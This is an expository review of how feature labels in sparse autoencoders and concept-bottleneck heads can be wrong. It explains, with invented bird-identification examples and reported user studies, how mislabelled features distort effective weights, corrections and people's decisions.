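The explanation for the physics abstract reads "plural nouns −1.2, plural nouns 1.6". Both labels are true, but the head uses the difference between the two features, which is whether the writing is scientific, and neither label mentions science. A reader who merges the two lines into one feature with a weight of 0.2 would expect the recipe to score 0.4 as well. Someone who wants to delete the irrelevant "plural nouns" feature can't tell which one it is.

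A real head would probably contain fewer duplicates than McCann's figures suggest. The 722 features come from many layers of two models, whereas a head usually reads one layer of one model. Many of the features also concern grammar, with labels such as "plural subjects" and "promotes plural verbs", so we should expect overlap. But some duplicates do come from a single part of one model, such as ten features labelled "she" and nine labelled "he".

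Detection can't reveal the problem, because it scores each feature separately. If two features share a label and are active on the same test texts, they get the same score. McCann proposes comparing each feature f with the k features whose activity is most similar. For each such neighbour g, the judge sees a text t⁺ that activates only f and a text t⁻ that activates only g. With J(t) as the judge's estimate, from f's label, that f is active on text t, the score is

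average over the k neighbours of P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)].

A label that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5, which is chance. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it would take roughly 32 times as many judge calls as one detection score. McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would take less compute. This correction is too crude because it would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101 but treat "plural NPs", which means almost the same thing, as a separate label.

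### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature's label can describe what activates it, such as "plural nouns", or what it does to the model's output, such as "promotes plural verbs", and the two can be very different for the same feature. For one latent from the profession classifier of Marks and colleagues, EleutherAI's automatic labeller described the activating tokens only as "various function words and punctuation marks". The latent makes words such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. Someone removing gender from the classifier might keep the latent based on the tokens that activate it, but would delete it based on the words it promotes.

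*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* scores effect-based labels by changing a feature while the model writes. With z as the label, the score is

S = average of [log p(z | text written with the feature changed) − log p(z | ordinary text)],

where p is a judge model's probability for the label. A positive score means that the change made the label a better description of the text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that seem impossible to label from their inputs have a clear effect. One of them makes the model write words about reputation.

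Researchers can also calculate a feature's likely effect without running the model on any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies the direction that a feature adds to the network's state by the matrix that turns this state into a score for each possible next token. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "cold". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models pointed to a coherent group of tokens, by thresholds that the researchers set after inspecting examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last.

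To check the calculation, Liu and Deng set selected latents to zero on real text. In 88–100% of pairs, this changed the score of the predicted token more than removing a comparison latent did. The result holds partly by construction, because the selected latents write in the direction of that token, but it confirms that later layers don't cancel the effect.

As with the John neuron, a reader of a sparse head mainly needs to know what activates the feature, but a label based on the feature's effects can help. The pronoun latent is probably active where the model predicts a word like "she" next, which describes its inputs better than "function words and punctuation" does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested descriptions against both inputs and outputs, and combinations of input-based and output-based descriptions did best on both tests.

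### Revising labels

A test that finds a wrong label can also help correct it. OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a label, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label. The revised labels scored higher in simulation.

Later methods look for harder counterexamples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and tested them on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, "stop the car" would be a much better test than a sentence about the weather. The paper also improved labels by splitting each one into components and refining it through a branching series of revisions. *SAGE* (2025) keeps several candidate labels for a feature and tests them against its real activations, which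 suits features that respond to more than one thing. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) repeats a similar process for three rounds by default and can rank the candidates on seven measures.

If the same score guides the revision and measures the result, it may improve only because the label has been fitted to the judge. A better check is to write new text from the label and see whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples in which text written from the Neuronpedia label did not activate the feature, while text written from the revised label activated it strongly. One label changed from web development instructions to the programming language Dart, and the other from third-person singular verbs to the word "Hates" in film titles. These are selected cases, so they show how large a correction can be but not how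 often labels need one.

Some methods label a feature without using the texts that activate it. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. For features not seen in training, the best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, but only 26.7% at layer 53. When the two labels disagree, either could be wrong. Agreement is not independent confirmation either, because the model was trained on Neuronpedia labels, with the less reliable ones filtered out.

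Tests meant to falsify a label can also count against the feature. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examined latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Phrases such as "let us" and "therefore" tend to accompany reasoning, and a sparse autoencoder can keep a simple cue like these while losing the more varied signal of the reasoning. In a small experiment, increasing the activity of such latents barely changed the model's benchmark results. "Reasoning" would be a misleading label for a latent that responds to "therefore", even if the label fits every top example.

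Sparse heads are more practical to test carefully because they use so few features. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder with 65,536 latents to compare collections of text, and relabelled only the 200 latents that differed most between them. For a head with 16 latents, detection at the prices above would cost about ten cents. Most of the work would be finding the right texts, such as near misses, translations, and examples that activate the feature only weakly.

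## How a wrong label changes what the weights say

One wrong label can make a head's other weights misleading too. If a score mixes two concepts, training adjusts the head's weight on a second score to compensate. That second weight can then have the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, for its concept, even though the second score is labeled correctly.

### Effective weights

Let c list the true concepts in an image, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let z list the model's concept scores. To a first approximation,

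z = Bc + e,

where the entry Bᵢₖ of the matrix B is the amount that concept k adds to score i, and e is everything else that affects the scores. With perfectly faithful labels, B would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

w·z = w·(Bc + e) = (Bᵀw)·c + w·e.

The head's weights w apply to the scores, but the concepts affect the model's output through the effective weights Bᵀw. The effective weight of concept k is Σᵢ wᵢBᵢₖ, the sum of its influence through every score.

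As an invented example, take a logit for one bird species that depends on two concepts, a striped wing and a black head. The score labelled "wing" responds mostly to the head, as wing concepts often did in the bird model that Saralajew and Pastor trained on class-level labels:

- "wing" score = 0.2 × wing + 0.9 × head
- "head" score = head

The stated weights are +1.0 for "wing" and −0.5 for "head", so a black head seems to count against the species. The effective weights are 1.0 × 0.2 = +0.2 for the wing and 1.0 × 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for the head, so a black head counts in favour of the species, twice as much as a striped wing does. Both sets of weights give the same logit and so the same predictions.

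The next table compares the model's logit with the one a person would get by looking at the bird and applying the stated weights.

| Bird | Logit from the stated weights | Model's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wing, pale head | 0 | 0 |
| Striped wing, pale head | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Plain wing, black head | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Striped wing, black head | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The two columns nearly agree on birds with both markings. If most birds of the species have both, the explanations will look convincing on typical photographs, and the problem will appear only on unusual birds.

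A refitted head can learn such weights even when it is trained correctly. If +0.2 and +0.4 are the correct weights for the true concepts, then +1.0 and −0.5 are the only weights on these two scores that have the same effect. The negative weight on "head" cancels the excess evidence about the head concept in the "wing" score. An oracle head would apply +0.2 and +0.4 to the faulty scores, which is why oracle heads could fail on the drawn shapes where refitted heads were nearly perfect.

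A designer who has human annotations for some images could estimate B by regressing each score on the annotated concepts, and then publish Bᵀw next to w. This works poorly if striped wings and black heads nearly always occur together, because the regression can't separate their effects. The designer would then need masked or edited images. Real scores also don't respond exactly linearly to concepts, so B gives only average responses.

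Weights can mislead even when every label is right, if the list of concepts omits one that affects the scores. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a diver gets closer to both. Both distances follow the curve of the Earth at the traveller's depth, so they add up to half a circle. Suppose a head gives each distance a weight of −0.5 per kilometre. Moving along the surface changes the two contributions by equal and opposite amounts, so the logit stays the same. Diving one kilometre shortens the half-circle by π kilometres, which raises the logit by π/2, or about 1.6. The explanation would mention the two poles, although the logit depends only on depth.

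Parisini and colleagues look for such cases by comparing the directions of named concepts with those of sparse-autoencoder latents. They call a pair of concepts frustrated if the concepts' relations to some latent contradict their relation to each other. Across 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, their score was higher for the round Earth, but only when they gave more importance to directions that affect the prediction. Ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish the two worlds.

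### Corrections and weight edits

A person can edit concept scores to estimate what the model would predict for a different input. In the invented example, a bird with both markings has a "wing" score of 1.1 and a logit of 0.6. Setting "wing" to zero lowers the logit by 1.1, to −0.5. If the bird really had a plain wing, the logit would fall by only 0.2, to 0.4. The edit overstates the wing's influence by a factor of more than five because it also removes most of the evidence about the head.

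A truthful correction can do harm for the same reason. A bird with a black head and a plain wing has a "wing" score of 0.9. An expert who sees the plain wing and sets the score to zero lowers the logit from 0.4 to −0.5, which could make a correct identification wrong. In training, a black head never occurred with a "wing" score of zero, except through noise. Someone who knew B could lower the score by 0.2 for each absent striped wing, but would leave this bird's score alone because the model already produces 0.9 for a plain wing and a black head.

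Editing a weight has similar side effects. Changing the weight on score i by Δ changes the effective weight of every concept k by Δ × Bᵢₖ.

| Edit | Stated weights: wing, head | Effective weights: wing, head |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0, −0.5 | +0.2, +0.4 |
| Raise "wing" by 0.5 | +1.5, −0.5 | +0.3, +0.85 |
| Delete "wing" | 0, −0.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| Delete "head" | +1.0, 0 | +0.2, +0.9 |

The last row is the most worrying. Someone who wants the model to ignore the head deletes the correctly labelled "head" feature, which more than doubles the head's influence. SHIFT has the same risk if a reader deletes the latents that are clearly about gender but keeps a mislabelled one that the deleted latents were partly cancelling.

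### Mismeasured predictors

Two statistical results about regressions with errors in their predictors apply to sparse heads. The simpler one is attenuation. Suppose an outcome equals a concept with variance 1, but we regress it on a score equal to the concept plus independent noise of variance σ². The fitted weight is then 1/(1 + σ²) instead of 1. With σ² = 0.36 it is 0.74, so the concept looks less important than it is.

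With several correlated concepts, the lost weight moves elsewhere. Suppose only a curved bill matters for a species, but curved bills and long tails have a correlation ρ of 0.8. The bill score has the same noise as before and the tail score is exact. Least squares gives

- weight on "bill" = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + σ²) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5
- weight on "tail" = ρ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

These figures are also only an illustration, and a logistic head with an elastic net penalty would give somewhat different ones. The tail gets a substantial weight even though it makes no difference to the species and its label is perfect. B has no mixing, so the weights correctly describe how the model responds to bills and tails. They are wrong only about what distinguishes the species, so they would mislead a naturalist who wanted to learn about birds from the model, but not someone auditing it.

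The other result concerns errors that depend on other predictors. In the wing example, the score differs from the true wing concept by −0.8 × wing + 0.9 × head. The stated weight on "wing" is then five times its effective weight, and the sign for the head is reversed. Noise in a single predictor can only shrink its weight, but these errors can change weights in any direction, so a reader can't assume that a wrong label only makes a concept look less important.

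The head receives one score per concept for each photograph, so noise in the finished scores doesn't average out the way Schmalwasser and colleagues' flipped training labels did.

### Experiments with corrected concepts

Corrections help when the scores track their concepts well. In the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They also trained a version that emphasized the grade much more than the concepts. Inserting the true concepts into that model slightly increased its error, as expected from the algebra when scores don't match their labels.

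The effect of corrections also depended on the head. A head trained on true concepts made the best use of a full set of corrections but was slightly less accurate without any. A linear head benefited less from corrections than a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The result is discouraging for sparse heads, which are linear, but it comes from one x-ray task.

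On birds, the linear head took unbounded scores as input, so they had to choose a number for "absent". They used the 5th percentile of each score over the training set, and the 95th for "present". In the wing example, a low-percentile score would occur mainly on birds with pale heads, so the correction would again change the evidence about the bird's head.

Correcting every concept couldn't restore the accuracy of Park and colleagues' bird models when 40% of the training labels were flipped, but it worked better with less noise. Accuracy after full correction was 98.4% with 10% of labels flipped, 95.7% with 20% and 89.4% with 30%. Since all the concepts are then right, the remaining errors come from the head or from how the correction encodes "present" and "absent". For Le Conte's sparrow, the weights kept roughly their original order at 20% noise, but at 40%, "grey back" had almost no influence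 and "orange upper tail" had a negative weight. Models trained on noisy labels also lost more accuracy when the researchers deliberately entered a few wrong corrections.

Changes to training can undo part of the damage from wrong labels. Park and colleagues raised species accuracy at 20% noise by about four points with a method that favours solutions whose error changes little when the network's parameters change. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that flipped labels generally reduced the benefit of corrections less when the model was trained with a different loss. Both experiments used random flips rather than consistent mistakes.

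*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tested corrections on a sparse head with about five weights per class. One correction kept only the scores of concepts that the bird annotations marked as present and set all others to zero. The paper concludes that yes-or-no labels can't fully replace the learned scores. Gently raising the scores of concepts that were present gave a better balance between fixing errors and spoiling correct predictions. This fits the wing example, where changing a score slightly does less unintended harm than overwriting it.

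The paper also includes a control that other studies of corrections could adopt. The control shuffles which annotation goes with which score, while keeping the number of positive annotations per image the same. If shuffled corrections repaired as many predictions as real ones, the repairs would not be evidence that the scores match their names.

### Several labels in one explanation

An explanation with fewer features has fewer labels that could be wrong. If each label has a 0.9 probability of being right, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for five features and 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04 for 30. The 0.9 is illustrative, and no study in this field supports a single figure.

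The chance that every label is right is a harsh summary, because it treats a feature that contributes almost nothing like one that decides the outcome. A better summary weights each possible error by the size of its contribution:

misdescribed share = Σⱼ |wⱼzⱼ|(1 − pⱼ) / Σⱼ |wⱼzⱼ|,

where pⱼ is the probability that label j is right for the image in question. To explain a choice between two classes, the contributions to the margin can take the place of wⱼzⱼ. In the lemon example, feature 17 supplied 2.60 of the 4.10 margin over "orange", and feature 204 supplied none. If only "yellow colour" is wrong, 63% of the margin has a false description. If only "citrus fruit" is wrong, the figure is zero, although one label in three is false in both cases.

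Under the same assumption that each label has a 0.9 chance of being right, the expected share of the explanation that is wrong is 10% for a list of any length. But a short list is more likely to be either entirely right or badly wrong. With five equal contributions, there is an 8% chance that at least two labels, and so at least 40% of the explanation, are wrong. With 30 equal contributions, at least one label is almost certainly wrong, but it would be extremely rare for 40% of the explanation to be wrong.

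This measure still does not capture the side effects on other weights. For the bird with both markings, "wing" contributes 1.1 and "head" −0.5, so the mislabelled "wing" feature accounts for 69% of the total absolute contribution. The "head" feature makes up the other 31% and is labelled correctly, but its negative contribution still gives the false impression that black heads count against the species.

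Label errors are probably not independent, because the same process usually produces all the labels. A vision-language model that is weak on textures will get many texture concepts wrong together, and class-level labels led the bird model to use the bird's head to predict wing, body and tail concepts. If errors always occurred together, all the labels would be right with a probability of 0.9, whether there were five or 30. Real linear heads probably lie somewhere between this extreme and independence, so multiplying probabilities makes long explanations look worse than they are. It also leaves out the risk that one systematic mistake spoils a whole explanation.

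### How selection changes the error rate

The share of wrong labels can be different among the features in a head than among all the candidates. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 candidate features have wrong labels, and the head keeps nine of the 900 correctly labelled features (1%) and three of the 100 mislabelled ones (3%). Three of the 12 selected features, or 25%, then have wrong labels, compared with 10% of the candidates. A five-feature explanation drawn from this head would have all its labels right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), instead of 59% (0.9⁵).

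A head might favour mislabelled features because training selects features that predict well. A "wing" score that responds to the whole species is a better predictor than one that responds only to wings, and the penalty on nonzero weights favours a single feature that can replace several. But if wrong labels mostly belong to noisy features that predict little, the head will tend to drop them. If it selected mislabelled features at a third of the normal rate, they would make up only about 4% of the features it uses.

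The best available evidence comes from Park and colleagues' noisy bird models, where label noise did most of its damage to about 23% of the concepts. In 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all among these susceptible ones. If influence and susceptibility were unrelated, this would happen in roughly one species in 2,000. One likely reason for the overlap is that both groups consist largely of markings the species actually has. Those markings give the head its positive evidence, but each is rare across the dataset, so a model trained on noisy labels tends to miss them.

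That experiment concerns inaccurate scores under random noise, so it doesn't show how often heads select features with false names. But it shows that average concept accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on the concepts that matter most. Testing a random sample of a feature dictionary has the same weakness, and testing the features that a head uses avoids it.

### People given wrong explanations

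People like concept explanations partly for their form. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app liked them because they break an identification into the parts that birders use and teach. A label such as "striped wing" has the same appeal even when it is false. Several experiments have tested how wrong explanations affect people's decisions.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 136 people each identified 12 birds, before and after seeing an AI's answer and an explanation. Half of the answers and half of the explanations were deliberately wrong. For some participants the explanation was a short description of the bird, and for others it was three similar photographs. With descriptions, non-experts identified 48.8% of birds correctly when the explanation was right and 42.9% when it was wrong. With photographs, the figures were 49.3%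 and 36.7%. Wrong descriptions did not significantly change how often non-experts adopted correct advice, so the evidence of harm is stronger for photographs.

Right explanations could also mislead. When the AI was wrong and an expert had started with the correct answer, the expert kept that answer 57% of the time if the similar photographs were inconsistent with the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they all matched the AI's. In this study, though, a "wrong" explanation was one that didn't fit the predicted species. A description could fit the species and still misstate what the network had used, which is the usual problem with feature labels.

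In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian with advice from an AI. They made the advice always correct to isolate the effect of the explanations. The wrong explanations described features visible in the picture but attributed them to the wrong style, so people could not detect the error just by looking at the building.

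| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The difference between correct and wrong explanations was significant while people had support. Spitzer and colleagues also say that wrong explanations impaired people's later ability to do the task alone, but the difference was not significant after support ended (p = 0.085). People given wrong explanations still improved by 11 points over their first test. The evidence for an effect on understanding is somewhat better, since their written accounts of the three styles scored lower than those of people given advice alone (54.6% against 62.4%).

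Explanations can also be partly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of data over time. Highlighting showed which part of each graph the AI had supposedly used, and overlapped the part it had really used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted another 20 without it. They did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

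These percentages describe errors in highlights, so they don't translate into a tolerable error rate for concept labels. Two other findings apply more readily to labels. Some participants predicted the AI's answers well but misidentified the pattern it used, which suggests that people can learn to predict a model's answers from its explanations without understanding the model. Participants' own ratings also matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking users whether they understand a model is least informative when its labels are wrong.

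*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a task closer to sparse heads. Participants saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts, decided which concepts were present in an image, and guessed the model's prediction. This design could test labels directly if some images showed one concept without another that normally occurs with it. With the invented wing model, participants shown only birds with both markings would predict the output correctly. For a black-headed bird with a plain wing, they would predict −0.5, while the model gives +0.4.
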